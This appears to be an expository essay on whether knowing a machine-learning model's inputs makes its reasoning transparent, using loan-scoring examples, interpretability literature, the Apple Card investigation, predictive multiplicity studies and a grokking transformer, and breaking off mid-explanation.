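# Transparency of inputs and transparency of reasoning in machine-learning decision systems

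## Inputs, models and what "transparent" can mean

Some people consider a machine-learning system transparent if its designers have restricted it to a short list of known, acceptable facts about each case, such as a borrower's income and repayment history. Others reply that such a system can still be a black box, because a person may know every input without knowing how the system combines them.

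In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from past examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Banks use such rules to score borrowers, employers to sort applicants, and some courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The people these systems score, and the officials who supervise the systems, often want to know why a system reached a particular decision. Whether a list of inputs answers their question depends a good deal on how one defines "transparent".

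### One loan application

A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank records facts about her and passes some of them to its scoring software. Each fact it passes on is a *feature*, or input. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the features behind the American FICO credit score include the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose this bank uses only three features: monthly income in thousands of dollars, the share of income that goes to existing debts, and the number of past defaults. Her values are 3, 0.4 and 1.

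The *model* is the learned rule that turns these values into a score. An invented one might read:

score = 50 + (10 × income) − (50 × debt share) − (15 × defaults)

Her score is 50 + 30 − 20 − 15, or 45. The bank then applies a threshold, lending only to applicants who score 50 or above, so it refuses her. A manager chose this threshold, which is not part of the model. With a threshold of 40, the bank would have approved her loan using the same model and the same file.

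This model is *additive*, meaning that it sums a separate contribution from each feature, so her income doesn't change how much a default counts against her. An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, and a model may contain many of them. The bank could have trained a different type of model that takes the same three numbers through thousands of intermediate steps and also arrives at 45, and her file would look the same.

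*Transparency of inputs* means knowing which features the model receives and what values they had in her case. *Transparency of reasoning* means knowing how the model gets from those values to 45. A *black box* is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see, but whose way of getting from one to the other is secret or too complex to follow. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, writes the trained model as a function *f* from inputs *X* to outputs *Y*. In this notation, knowing the inputs means knowing *X* and this applicant's place in it, and the disagreement is over *f*.

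### What people choose and what training settles

The weights 10, 50 and 15 would come from training. The bank collects records of past borrowers, each with its features and known outcome, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions are close to the recorded outcomes. The bank then tests the model on borrowers whose records it kept out of training, since a model can do well on its training records by fitting chance patterns in them.

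*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two algorithms, the trainer and the screener. The trainer takes in data and produces a rule, and the screener is that rule, which scores each applicant. People make the choices that go into the trainer. They choose the outcome to predict, and a lender that predicts any missed payment will get a different screener from one that predicts total loss. They choose the past cases, which for a bank will mostly be people it lent to, because nobody observed whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. They also choose the type of model and the candidate features. *Input control* is part of choosing features, and means restricting a model to a known list of permitted ones. It is often used to keep out a *protected characteristic*, a trait such as race or sex on which the law forbids basing certain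 decisions.

Patterns in the data determine which of the permitted features the screener uses. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of hiring police officers. If left-handed and right-handed officers have done equally well in the past, the trainer will not use handedness. If officers with a college degree have done much better or worse than others, it will probably use the degree. So a list of permitted features is an upper limit on what the screener uses. A reader of the bank's list learns that defaults may count, but not how much, if at all.

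Kleinberg and colleagues draw a reassuring conclusion from the same facts. They argue that, given the human choices, the screener cannot do "literally anything", and that the training algorithm is in some sense the opposite of a black box. They are partly right, since an auditor who has the chosen outcome, the features and the data can run the training again and compare the results. But a rule that follows inevitably from certain choices may still be unreadable, just as hardly anyone can see the product of two forty-digit numbers by looking at them. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves insist that nobody can determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code, and that one has to run it. By transparency they mean that an auditor can examine the training data and experiment with the screener, and they want the law to make companies store what the auditor would need.

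### Three sources of opacity

In a much-cited 2016 article, Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity that can keep an outsider from following a decision. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists them as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. These lie with the bank, the outsider and the model respectively, and input control affects each differently.

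Restricting a model's inputs does not by itself reduce secrecy. If a bank shortens its list of features but keeps the list private, outsiders learn nothing new. Publishing the list removes some of the secrecy, though the weights may stay private. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this kind of opacity "shallow" because the party in power could find a justification if it wanted to. Lenders have a reason to keep details private, since borrowers could use them to raise their scores without becoming better able to repay. Lipton observes that a borrower can improve a debt ratio, and so the score, by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount.

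Input control helps somewhat more with lack of expertise. Most people understand what a default is, but few would understand a feature that a data scientist had built from forty columns of transaction records. A short list of familiar features therefore removes one obstacle for lay readers, though they will still need someone to explain what a weight is and what the model does with it.

Complexity makes models opaque even to experts. Burrell traced this opacity to a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematical optimisation and human-scale reasoning. Fewer features mean fewer dimensions, and Räz accepts as a general rule that a model becomes less interpretable as the number of its inputs grows. Advocates of input control are therefore right that fewer inputs help, but how much they help depends on the type of model. An additive model with five features fits on an index card, while a model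 with many interactions among the same five may be too complex for anyone to understand. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) locates technical opacity in the complicated and non-intuitive relationships between inputs and outputs. A list of permitted features limits which inputs the model can use but reveals little about how the model relates them to its outputs.

### Two sets of distinctions

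Lipton argues that people who call a model interpretable often mean different things. He describes transparency as the opposite of "blackbox-ness", involving some understanding of how the model works. It can apply at three levels.

A model is *simulatable* if a person could take the input data and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. The loan formula above easily meets this standard. But no family of models is automatically simulatable. Lipton thinks that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, could be less transparent than a compact neural network (a model made of layers of simple numerical units, with connections that are adjusted during training).

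*Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. A model built on anonymous or heavily engineered features therefore fails the test, however simple its arithmetic. A bank with a short list of plain features has met part of the requirement. But Lipton warns that the weights can shift with the selection of features. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. A bank that removes a feature from its list may change what the remaining weights mean, and a reader who interprets them one at a time could badly misread them.

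Lipton uses *algorithmic transparency* narrowly, to mean transparency of the learning procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but nobody had such a guarantee for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote, and the gap remains. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates "prediction opacity" from "learning opacity" and notes that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how a network learns.

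Lipton distinguishes all of this from *post-hoc explanation*, in which a separate method produces an account of a finished model's behaviour. Such an account can be useful without revealing the mechanism, just as people can explain their decisions in words without revealing how their brains work.

Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), divides transparency differently, into three kinds. Creel, a philosopher writing mainly about scientific computing, sets aside secrecy and lack of skill to focus on the opacity that even competent users face. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the rule the system follows to turn any input into an output, which at the bank would be the scoring formula. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule, including, say, a routine that silently treats a missing income as zero. *Run transparency*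 is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. At the bank, this would include knowing that the program read one default from this woman's file, perhaps because a clerk had entered someone else's default there.

Each of the three can be present without the others, and Creel gives examples. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same function in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. They knew which function they wanted but did not understand how the code computed it. Conversely, a patient person could trace how every unit in a small neural network responds to one input and still be unable to say why the network classified it correctly or how much each unit contributed.

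Creel also objects to simulatability, at least if it means following a single case. The only path anyone can trace through a program might be the one that leads straight to an error message, and being able to trace it would not make the program transparent. Similarly, if a bank explains every step of its decision to refuse someone a loan, she learns one path through the model. That is useful to her, but she might still not know how the model treats other applicants.

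In neither scheme does knowledge of the inputs amount to a whole category. It supplies a part of several:

| Kind of transparency | What one must be able to know or do | What knowledge of the inputs supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (Lipton) | Redo the whole calculation by hand in reasonable time | The starting values |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | Say what each feature, weight and step means | The meaning of the features |
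| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | Understand how the training procedure behaves | Almost nothing |
| Functional transparency (Creel) | State the rule that leads from features to score | The quantities that the rule may use |
| Structural transparency (Creel) | Explain how the code carries out the rule | Almost nothing |
| Run transparency (Creel) | Reconstruct what happened when the bank scored this applicant | The values that the program read |

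### A quarrel partly about a word

Some definitions settle the dispute before it starts. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, takes up a notion named after the philosopher Paul Humphreys: a process is opaque when the responsible person cannot survey, in good time, the steps from a *known* input to a known and useful output. On that definition more information about inputs could never be the cure, because the definition already grants it. (The condition about time is debatable. Creel replies to Humphreys that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, and that one can perfectly well inspect it afterwards.)

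Under another definition of algorithmic transparency, people need only know what the inputs are and that an algorithm is in use. The bank meets this standard once it publishes its three features and tells applicants that software scores them, but it may still not be transparent by Lipton's standard. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* finds little consensus on what "algorithmic transparency" means, so two people could agree on every fact about the bank and still disagree about whether it is transparent.

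Some disagreement remains even after both sides agree on their terms. Advocates of input control may be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that input control makes a model transparent, including its reasoning. The weak claim is that input control makes transparency of reasoning unnecessary, because people know enough about the inputs that they don't need to read the model's rule. Critics reject the weak claim, at least for decisions that matter to people. Some would explain the opaque model after it is built. Others would start with an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough in form for a person to follow.

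A single model that uses only permitted features but whose rule nobody can follow would refute the strong claim. The weak claim is compatible with this because it concedes that such models exist, but "unnecessary" is incomplete until someone says for what purpose. An auditor looking for discrimination, a borrower contesting a refusal and an engineer hunting for a fault may each need to know something different. Kleinberg and colleagues use wording close to the strong claim, but their argument seems to support a version of the weak claim limited to proving discrimination.

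Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, defend something like the weak claim for public bodies in the United States. They distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see what government is doing, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires government to justify what it does. They argue that an agency can meet legal demands for reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning, which is more than a list of features but much less than the full rule.

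Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, states the weak claim most plainly, arguing that opaque algorithms are acceptable once people know enough about them to confine them to settings where they can do no unacceptable harm. Inputs are one of five things to know, along with the training data, the function, the possible outputs and the boundaries within which the machine operates. In Robbins's view, an algorithm that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or harmless needs no further explanation if people know these things and it works. Robbins does not extend this to the woman at the bank, because a refused loan can do real harm and the person refused deserves to know how the lender reached the decision. Robbins would sooner bar opaque algorithms from such decisions than look for ways to make them explainable.

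## The case for controlling what goes in

Suppose a man applies to the bank that refused the woman a loan, and his file matches hers, with an income of 3, a debt share of 0.4 and one default. If the bank's model uses only those three features, he also scores 45. This is true whether the model is the additive formula or one with thousands of intermediate steps, because the inputs are identical for both applicants. In symbols, if *x* stands for the permitted features and *a* for an excluded one such as sex, the model computes *f*(*x*), which is the same for a given *x* whatever the value of *a*.

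An auditor can confirm this guarantee without understanding *f*, by checking which fields the bank's software passes to the model and that nobody adjusts the score afterwards on other grounds. (A model with a random element might give the two applicants different scores, but it would give them the same chance of each score.) No human lender who meets applicants can offer the same guarantee, since a manager who resolves to ignore an applicant's sex still knows it. The New York State Department of Financial Services says in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) that before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of the 1970s, American credit managers relied on "judgment" or "intuition", and women typically had to provide a male co-signer.

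The guarantee applies only to comparisons between people who match on every permitted feature. Men and women may still fare differently as groups, and the permitted features may still carry information about the excluded one.

### Checking the file and testing the range

A known list of inputs also helps people find mistakes. If a clerk has entered someone else's default in the woman's file, she can spot it, and the bank can run the model again without it. She would then score 60 and get her loan, without anyone needing to know the weight on defaults. Such errors are common. The New York State Department of Financial Services cites a 2013 finding by the Federal Trade Commission that 5% of consumers' credit reports contained errors serious enough to raise their cost of borrowing. An earlier study by consumer groups found errors that would lead to a refusal of credit in 25% of reports. Mistakes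 are easier to find when the list is short, since the woman can check three values in a minute but could hardly check four hundred.

A short list of inputs also makes testing easier. Suppose the tester tries incomes from 0 to 20 in steps of 0.5, debt shares from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and zero to five defaults. That gives 41 × 21 × 6, or 5,166 combinations, and a computer can score them all in moments, even if the model is a black box. The tester can then look for places where a higher income lowers the score, or where a tiny change in debt moves it by 30 points. The method misses anything odd between the grid points, and it becomes impractical as the list grows, since twenty features with ten values each give 10²⁰ combinations.

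### Robbins's envelope

Robbins bases a more general defence of opaque machines on this kind of knowledge. In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach, which factories often mark on the floor so that people stay out. The philosopher Luciano Floridi gives the example of a dishwasher. Instead of building a humanoid robot to stand at the sink, engineers put a simple machine in a closed box where it can do the job. Floridi used the envelope to explain when robots succeed, and Robbins uses it to decide when an AI system is acceptable. Robbins says people must know five things about a system, from its training data to its boundaries, to help them keep it from doing harm.

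In this scheme, inputs are the combined data that reach the machine through its sensors or code, while boundaries are the situations in which it will operate. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can check the one floor on which it runs for problems. Nobody could do that for a robot that guides blind people around a city, however well its makers had documented its cameras and microphones. Robbins does not insist on few inputs, and controlling them matters more when the outputs are dangerous. A program that plays the board game Go could receive live security-camera footage from all over the world without doing harm, because it could still only output a legal Go move.

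The most detailed example in Robbins's *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) is Cortis, software that listens to emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. It outputs "true" or "false", so Robbins can go through every possible result without knowing how the software works. If it correctly detects an arrest, it may help save a life. If it signals an arrest that isn't happening, an ambulance may make a needless trip. If it correctly detects no arrest, the call goes on as before. If it misses an arrest, the caller is no worse off than if the software had not existed. Robbins adds that the software is 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and detects arrests 30 seconds sooner on average.

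The claim about missed arrests is open to doubt. In a footnote, Robbins credits the philosopher Seumas Miller with the worry that operators may come to assume there is no arrest unless the software signals one. An operator might then miss an arrest they would have recognised unaided, leaving the caller worse off than without the software. To rule this out, someone would have to observe how operators behave once they have the software, because a list of its inputs and outputs wouldn't show this.

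Doctors using the mole classifier benefit from knowing what data it was trained on. Robbins notes that developers trained such classifiers mostly on images from fair-skinned patients, and that the classifiers do poorly on darker skin. A doctor who knows what the training images were can test the classifier on darker skin before relying on it there, without any explanation of how it works. When it labels a mole malignant, a biopsy will confirm or correct the label. Robbins says less about cancers the software labels harmless. Those patients may never have a biopsy, so the case for using the software must rest on tests of how many cancers it misses compared with dermatologists.

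Robbins calls envelopment a "workaround" for AI's transparency problem, and says that enveloped machines "can remain black boxes". This fits the weak claim but not the strong one. An envelope has to prevent harm as well as describe the machine, which explains his exception for loans. A bank could document all five items for its scoring software, but refusing a loan would itself still harm the applicant.

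In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) offers another reason for the exception. A doctor can verify a diagnosis with a biopsy, but nobody can independently verify that a firm has found the best candidate for a job, or that a lender was right to reject someone. In such cases people have to evaluate the considerations behind the output. Robbins thinks a list of inputs won't reveal those considerations, because a model that never receives race may still learn stand-ins for it, such as an address. He still advises against black-box models wherever interpretability is required.

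### Envelopes at a Danish agency

Robbins's examples are thought experiments about real products. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) studies an organisation that was already working in much this way, the Danish Business Authority, which has about 700 employees and runs the country's online business register. Between August 2018 and October 2020, the researchers interviewed its data scientists and case workers about eight machine-learning projects. They recognised envelopment in the staff's work, although the staff had not taken the idea from the literature.

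One agency's project used a neural network to check whether documents were signed. An outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, and it classified the toy as a signed document. The agency had known that the model's input was an image, but it had not controlled which images got through, and the model's output was unpredictable for images unlike those in its training data. The agency then added a filter to screen out images that aren't documents. A list of features is therefore not quite enough for safe testing, because someone also has to keep the values within the range that the testers covered.

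The agency controlled its models in several other ways. It ruled out models that keep learning from incoming data and preferred to retrain its models periodically with the help of case workers. Case workers could adjust a model's threshold, or "mute" a model whose output they found useless. A person verified every decision a model suggested. One data scientist explained that if a company asks why the agency rejected its document, the case worker can say they looked at it and found no signature, and nobody has to ask what the neural network did.

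Asatiani and colleagues show that a public agency can run opaque models this way and that its staff find it workable. They did not measure how many errors the controls caught, and they could not examine long-term effects. Much also depends on the human check, which is easy for signatures because a case worker can see at a glance whether a page is signed. Predictions about whether a borrower would repay can't be checked that way. The researchers warn managers to try seriously to find an interpretable model before accepting a black box, even an enveloped one.

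### The catch-22

A bank that wants to use machine learning for loans might promise an explanation with every decision. Robbins argues that this would defeat the purpose of using machine learning, and names the problem after Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. An explanation is useful only if somebody can judge whether the considerations in it are acceptable. That person must already know which considerations are acceptable. But then the bank can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

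Suppose a system refuses a loan because the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A loan officer would overturn that decision. But the officer would accept an approval based on the applicant's low debt relative to savings and high income relative to rent. Robbins argues that anyone who can tell these explanations apart could have programmed the good considerations from the start. That would be the strictest form of input control, because people would choose both the features and the rule, leaving nothing opaque to explain.

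Buijsman (2023) argues in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that people can judge whether a decision was made for good reasons without being able to write rules for making it. People are very good at recognising cats, and at telling whether someone else has identified a cat on the right basis, but they find it very hard to write general rules for when something is a cat. They can likewise tell whether a driver acted for good reasons without being able to fully describe how to drive. According to Buijsman, this difficulty is the reason researchers turned to machine learning. A person may therefore be able to evaluate a model's explanations without being able to write rules that could replace the model.

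Buijsman's reply seems to me right about cats and driving, but loans are a harder case for it. Lenders can and do list acceptable considerations, such as income, debts and missed payments, though they can't easily write down how much each should count. Robbins infers that if we know which considerations are acceptable, we can program the decision, but a program also needs weights.

### Approved features with learned weights

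This gap leaves room for a middle course. The bank may be sure that income, debt share and defaults are proper to consider, yet have no idea whether a default should lower an applicant's score by 5 points or 15. It can approve the three features and let the training procedure estimate the weights from past borrowers' records. Machine learning then does something the bank could not have done by hand-coding, and the catch-22 no longer applies.

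However, somebody still has to find out what weights the training produced. A manager may agree that defaults should count without agreeing that one default should take off 60 points, which would lower the woman's score from 45 to 0. Robbins discusses an applicant who learns that a high debt-to-income ratio contributed to a refusal. She would not know whether her ratio was high enough to justify this, and Robbins thinks only someone with expertise in lending could judge. The ratio is an acceptable consideration, so the expert has to judge how heavily the model counted it. With an additive model, the expert can read the weight and object to it, but in a model with many interactions, a default may count heavily at one income and hardly at all at another, so there may be no single weight to read.

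The middle course also gives up some of what machine learning can discover. Robbins imagines a diagnostic model that relies on a patient's eye colour. Doctors would not know whether this was a good reason, but they could test it and, if it held up, use it in future diagnoses. A hospital that had restricted the model to features its doctors already approved of would have missed the connection. For loans, this loss may be acceptable, since few people want a lender to experiment with using traits like eye colour to judge their applications.

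### Looking for discrimination

An auditor may be able to find out whether a system discriminates even if nobody can read its weights. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this is easier with an algorithm than with a person. A manager who has turned down a woman for a job may lie about the reason or may not know it, since people often construct their reasons after the fact. With a screening algorithm, the auditor can change one feature of an applicant's file, run the algorithm again and see whether the result changes. If the firm has kept proper records, the auditor can also look up the choices the algorithm's designers made.

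These records help the auditor trace a disparity to its source. Suppose a firm's screener recommends fewer women than men for sales jobs. The designers may have chosen to predict an outcome that puts women at a disadvantage, or supplied features that do. The screener may make poor predictions from reasonable features. Or the female applicants may differ from the male ones, on average, because of disadvantages that arose before they applied. The law may treat these cases differently, and when humans make the decisions, it is often very hard to tell which one applies.

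The argument depends on firms keeping the records, and Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. The argument also supports recording the inputs more than restricting them. Kleinberg and colleagues would sometimes let an algorithm use race. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race than for equally able students of another. A model given race as an input can learn that the first group gets better college grades than its letters suggest, and adjust its predictions. A model without race can't make this correction, so two students whose files differ only in race will get the same score, as the exclusion guarantee requires, even though one of them deserved a better letter.

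### The Apple Card dispute

In November 2019 Goldman Sachs used the exclusion guarantee to defend itself in public. The bank had launched the Apple Card with Apple that August and made the credit decisions. A technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that it had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property in common. He called the algorithm a "black box", and a customer service agent could not explain the difference to him. One of Apple's co-founders then reported a similar gap between his terms and his wife's.

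Carey Halio, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs Bank, replied that "we do not know your gender or marital status" when people apply (Fortune, 2019). She added that the bank had worked with a third party to review its credit decisions for unintended bias (MacRumors, 2019). Fortune pointed out that permitted factors could still work against married women. A lender that looks at individual income may penalise the lower earner in a wealthy household, and a wife may have little credit history in her own name.

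The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates the bank, investigated both disparate treatment, the intentional use of a prohibited characteristic such as sex, and disparate impact, an unequal outcome for a protected group under a policy that looks neutral. The department ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. In 2021 it reported no evidence of unlawful discrimination of either kind. For every person who had complained to the department, the bank could also name the factors behind its decision, such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

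This supports the bank's claim that it did not use sex, but the department reached its conclusion by reading several thousand pages of records, comparing outcomes and asking the bank to account for individual decisions, rather than from a list of inputs. Its regression compared people with equivalent credit characteristics, so it did not examine why those characteristics might differ between women and men. The department observes that income, assets and credit history often reflect a long history of racial and gender discrimination.

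The bank's statement also didn't answer the couples' question. A woman with a twentieth of her husband's credit limit wants to know why, and it doesn't help her much to hear that her sex wasn't the reason. The bank could have told her the reason, as it later told the regulator, but the law required it to explain only refusals, not low limits. The department found no violation of the law here, though it criticised the bank's transparency and customer service. The Apple Card website now describes the kinds of data behind the bank's decisions.

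Under American federal law, a lender that can show that sex was not an input is now in a stronger position than Goldman Sachs was in 2019. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule removing disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The bureau maintains that the Act does not permit tests based on effects. A former senior bureau official called the rule "an open invitation" to big companies to discriminate by race and said that courts may well reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate impact claims remain possible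 under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, so the change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and other lending unrelated to housing.

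## Why a model with known inputs can still be a black box

A lender's decision depends on the facts in an applicant's file and on the rule that turns those facts into a score. Many rules can use the same facts, so a list of the facts doesn't identify the rule. Critics make this argument against the strong claim, and each step is hard to deny. The argument doesn't establish how much people still don't know once they know the inputs, or whether that ignorance affects anyone.

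### Two models with the same three features

Suppose a bank asks three yes/no questions. Does the applicant have a steady income (J), savings (S) and a record with no past default (N)? Each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 60. It might use either of these models:

Model A: score = 20 + 30J + 30S + 20N

Model B: score = 20 + 60(J × S) + 20N

Model A is additive. Model B contains an interaction, because J × S equals 1 only for someone who has both a steady income and savings. Three yes/no questions allow eight kinds of applicant:

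| Steady income | Savings | No past default | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 100, approved | 100, approved |
| yes | yes | no | 80, approved | 80, approved |
| yes | no | yes | 70, approved | 40, refused |
| yes | no | no | 50, refused | 20, refused |
| no | yes | yes | 70, approved | 40, refused |
| no | yes | no | 50, refused | 20, refused |
| no | no | yes | 40, refused | 40, refused |
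| no | no | no | 20, refused | 20, refused |

An applicant who has all three gets a score of 100 from either model. If he then loses his savings, model A gives him 70 and the bank approves him. Model B gives him 40 and the bank refuses him, because without savings his steady income no longer earns him any points under that model.

Model A approves anyone who has at least two of the following: a steady income, savings and a clean record. Model B approves only people with both a steady income and savings. Under model B, a past default lowers the score from 40 to 20 or from 100 to 80, which never changes the decision. Yet the bank could truthfully publish the same sentence about both models: "We consider your income, your savings and any past defaults." An applicant with a clean record and nothing else would want to know which model the bank uses, because finding a steady job would get her the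 loan under model A but would not even raise her score under model B.

These are only two of the 256 (2⁸) possible decision rules, since the bank can approve or refuse each of the eight kinds of applicant. Many of the rules are absurd, but even if the bank promises that a good fact will never count against anyone, 20 remain, including the one that approves everybody and the one that approves nobody.

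The formulas for model A and model B are both easy to follow, so either model could be a black box only if its formula were secret. The bank could fix that by publishing the formula next to the list of inputs. Larger models are harder to understand, even when their formulas are published.

### Whether the training data settle the rule

An advocate of input control might answer that banks don't choose freely among these rules. Training searches for the rule that best predicts repayment, so perhaps the features and past records together leave only one candidate.

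Knowing a model's inputs often leaves many possible rules for combining them. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) use the term *predictive multiplicity* for when models of nearly equal accuracy make conflicting predictions about the same people. They illustrate it with 100 past cases and two yes/no features, with 25 cases for each combination of answers. Everyone with exactly one of the two features had a positive outcome, and everyone with both or neither had a negative one. No linear rule (a weighted sum with a threshold) can get more than 75 of these cases right, and four different rules get 75. Any two of the four disagree about 50 cases, and all four don't agree on any case.

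Marx and colleagues then measured the effect in real records. One dataset has 18 features for each of 5,380 people whom COMPAS, an American court tool, had scored for their risk of reoffending. The most accurate linear model was wrong about roughly a third of them. Switching to a model with an error rate at most one percentage point higher could change the predictions for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that margin disagreed with the most accurate one. Across eight datasets, that share ranged from 4% to 53%. In a dataset on violent crime, the share was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

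The weights also varied. The best model added half a point for being 25 or younger, while another with exactly the same features and error rate added 10.3 points, and the two made opposite predictions about at least one person. Models can also make the same yes/no predictions but estimate different risks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which two such models put one person's risk at 9.3% and 40%. A lender that sets interest rates by risk would charge that person very different rates depending on which model it had chosen.

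Newer evidence from Catalonia is more reassuring. Its prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used its 43 features and the records of more than 17,500 releases to build 78 alternative models of similar accuracy. The models' weights differed considerably, but two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a given person 91% of the time. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, and most of the conflicting predictions were for people close to the threshold.

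These figures conflict less than they seem to. The 17% from the COMPAS records is the largest disagreement that Marx and colleagues could find between the original model and any single alternative, whereas the 9% in Catalonia is an average over pairs of models. The better comparison for the 44% is the roughly 30% of people on whom the Catalan models did not all agree, and searching more than 78 models might have raised that number. Singh and Castillo also required that an adverse fact never lower anyone's risk score, and they kept only models with similar error rates across groups. They think these requirements may partly explain the agreement. If so, some of the agreement that an advocate might attribute to the list of features came from limits on the form of the rule.

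How much the remaining disagreement between models matters depends on how people use the scores. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models for a selective American university, using the same features and methods but slightly different years of past data. The models were about equally accurate but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, apparently because the officers treated it as one consideration among many. But if a bank automatically refuses everyone who scores below 60, an applicant near the threshold may be refused because of an arbitrary choice between two models.

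### Trying every possible case

The strong claim is most plausible when there are very few inputs. A model with *n* yes/no features has 2ⁿ possible cases. With three features there are eight, and anyone who can run the bank's model can enter all eight and record the results in a table. That table covers every output the model can give, even if the tester never sees the formula. But the tester needs access to the model as well as the list of inputs, and few applicants have that access.

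The number of cases doubles with every added feature. Ten features give 1,024 cases and twenty give 1,048,576. A computer that scores a thousand cases a second would take about 17 minutes to score every case with twenty features, and almost 35 years with forty. According to *Trust but Verify* (Gilson, 2022), credit decisions commonly rest on a few dozen variables, and a machine-learning model might use more than 600.

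Having a table also doesn't mean understanding it, because nobody can take in a million rows. Someone with a particular question, such as whether savings ever lower anyone's score, can still have a computer search the table for the answer.

Testers who can't try every case may change one feature at a time instead. Model A gives a score of 20 to an applicant who answers no to all three questions. Her score rises to 50 if she has only a steady income, 50 if she has only savings, and 40 if she has only a clean record. After these four tries, the tester concludes that the features are worth 30, 30 and 20 points, and has recovered the whole formula.

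The same four tries on model B give 20, 20, 20 and 40. The tester would conclude that income and savings add nothing, and would predict a score of 40 for someone with all three features, who in fact scores 100. Starting with all three features and removing one at a time also misleads the tester. Removing either income or savings lowers the score by 60 points, and removing the clean record lowers it by 20, so the tester would predict −40 for someone with none of the three, who in fact scores 20. Changing one feature at a time works only if the model has no interactions between features, and the tester can't know that without already knowing something about the rule.

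Most real features have more than two values. If a bank records monthly income in whole dollars up to 9,999, the debt share in whole percentages and up to ten defaults, these three features produce more than 11 million cases. Recording income in cents multiplies that by a hundred. If a feature is continuous, no table can be complete, because any grid leaves gaps between the values. These gaps are dangerous with some widely used models, which split people at exact cutoffs. Such a model may score someone who has lived at an address for 365 days quite differently from someone who has lived there for 364.

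When a model takes images or free text, there are too many possible cases to test them all. The neural network that checked signatures at the Danish Business Authority had a single input, a picture. A black-and-white picture of only 28 by 28 dots can take about 10²³⁶ forms, and there are about 10¹⁴³ ways to fill a hundred characters with letters and spaces. People may therefore learn far less about a model's behaviour from an input list with one entry than from a list of twenty yes/no questions. Advocates who want a testable model should limit the number of possible cases rather than the number of items on the list.

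### A complete table and an unknown method

Researchers have studied some neural networks whose output they knew for every possible input, and still did not know how the networks produced those outputs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to do modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, but with 113 positions instead of 12. For example, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

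There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible pairs of inputs. The researchers knew the right answer for every pair and could run the finished network on all of them. The network was trained on 30% of the pairs, and it received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 38 comes after 37. At first it memorised the training pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right, a delayed improvement called grokking. It had clearly found some general method, but the researchers could not tell which one from its answers, because every correct method gives the same answers.

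To find it, Nanda and colleagues had to take the network apart. They found that it places each number at an angle on a circle. With 113 positions, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 lies at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3. The angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9, the position of 37. The network works with the sines and cosines of the angles, and combines them with identities that students learn in trigonometry:

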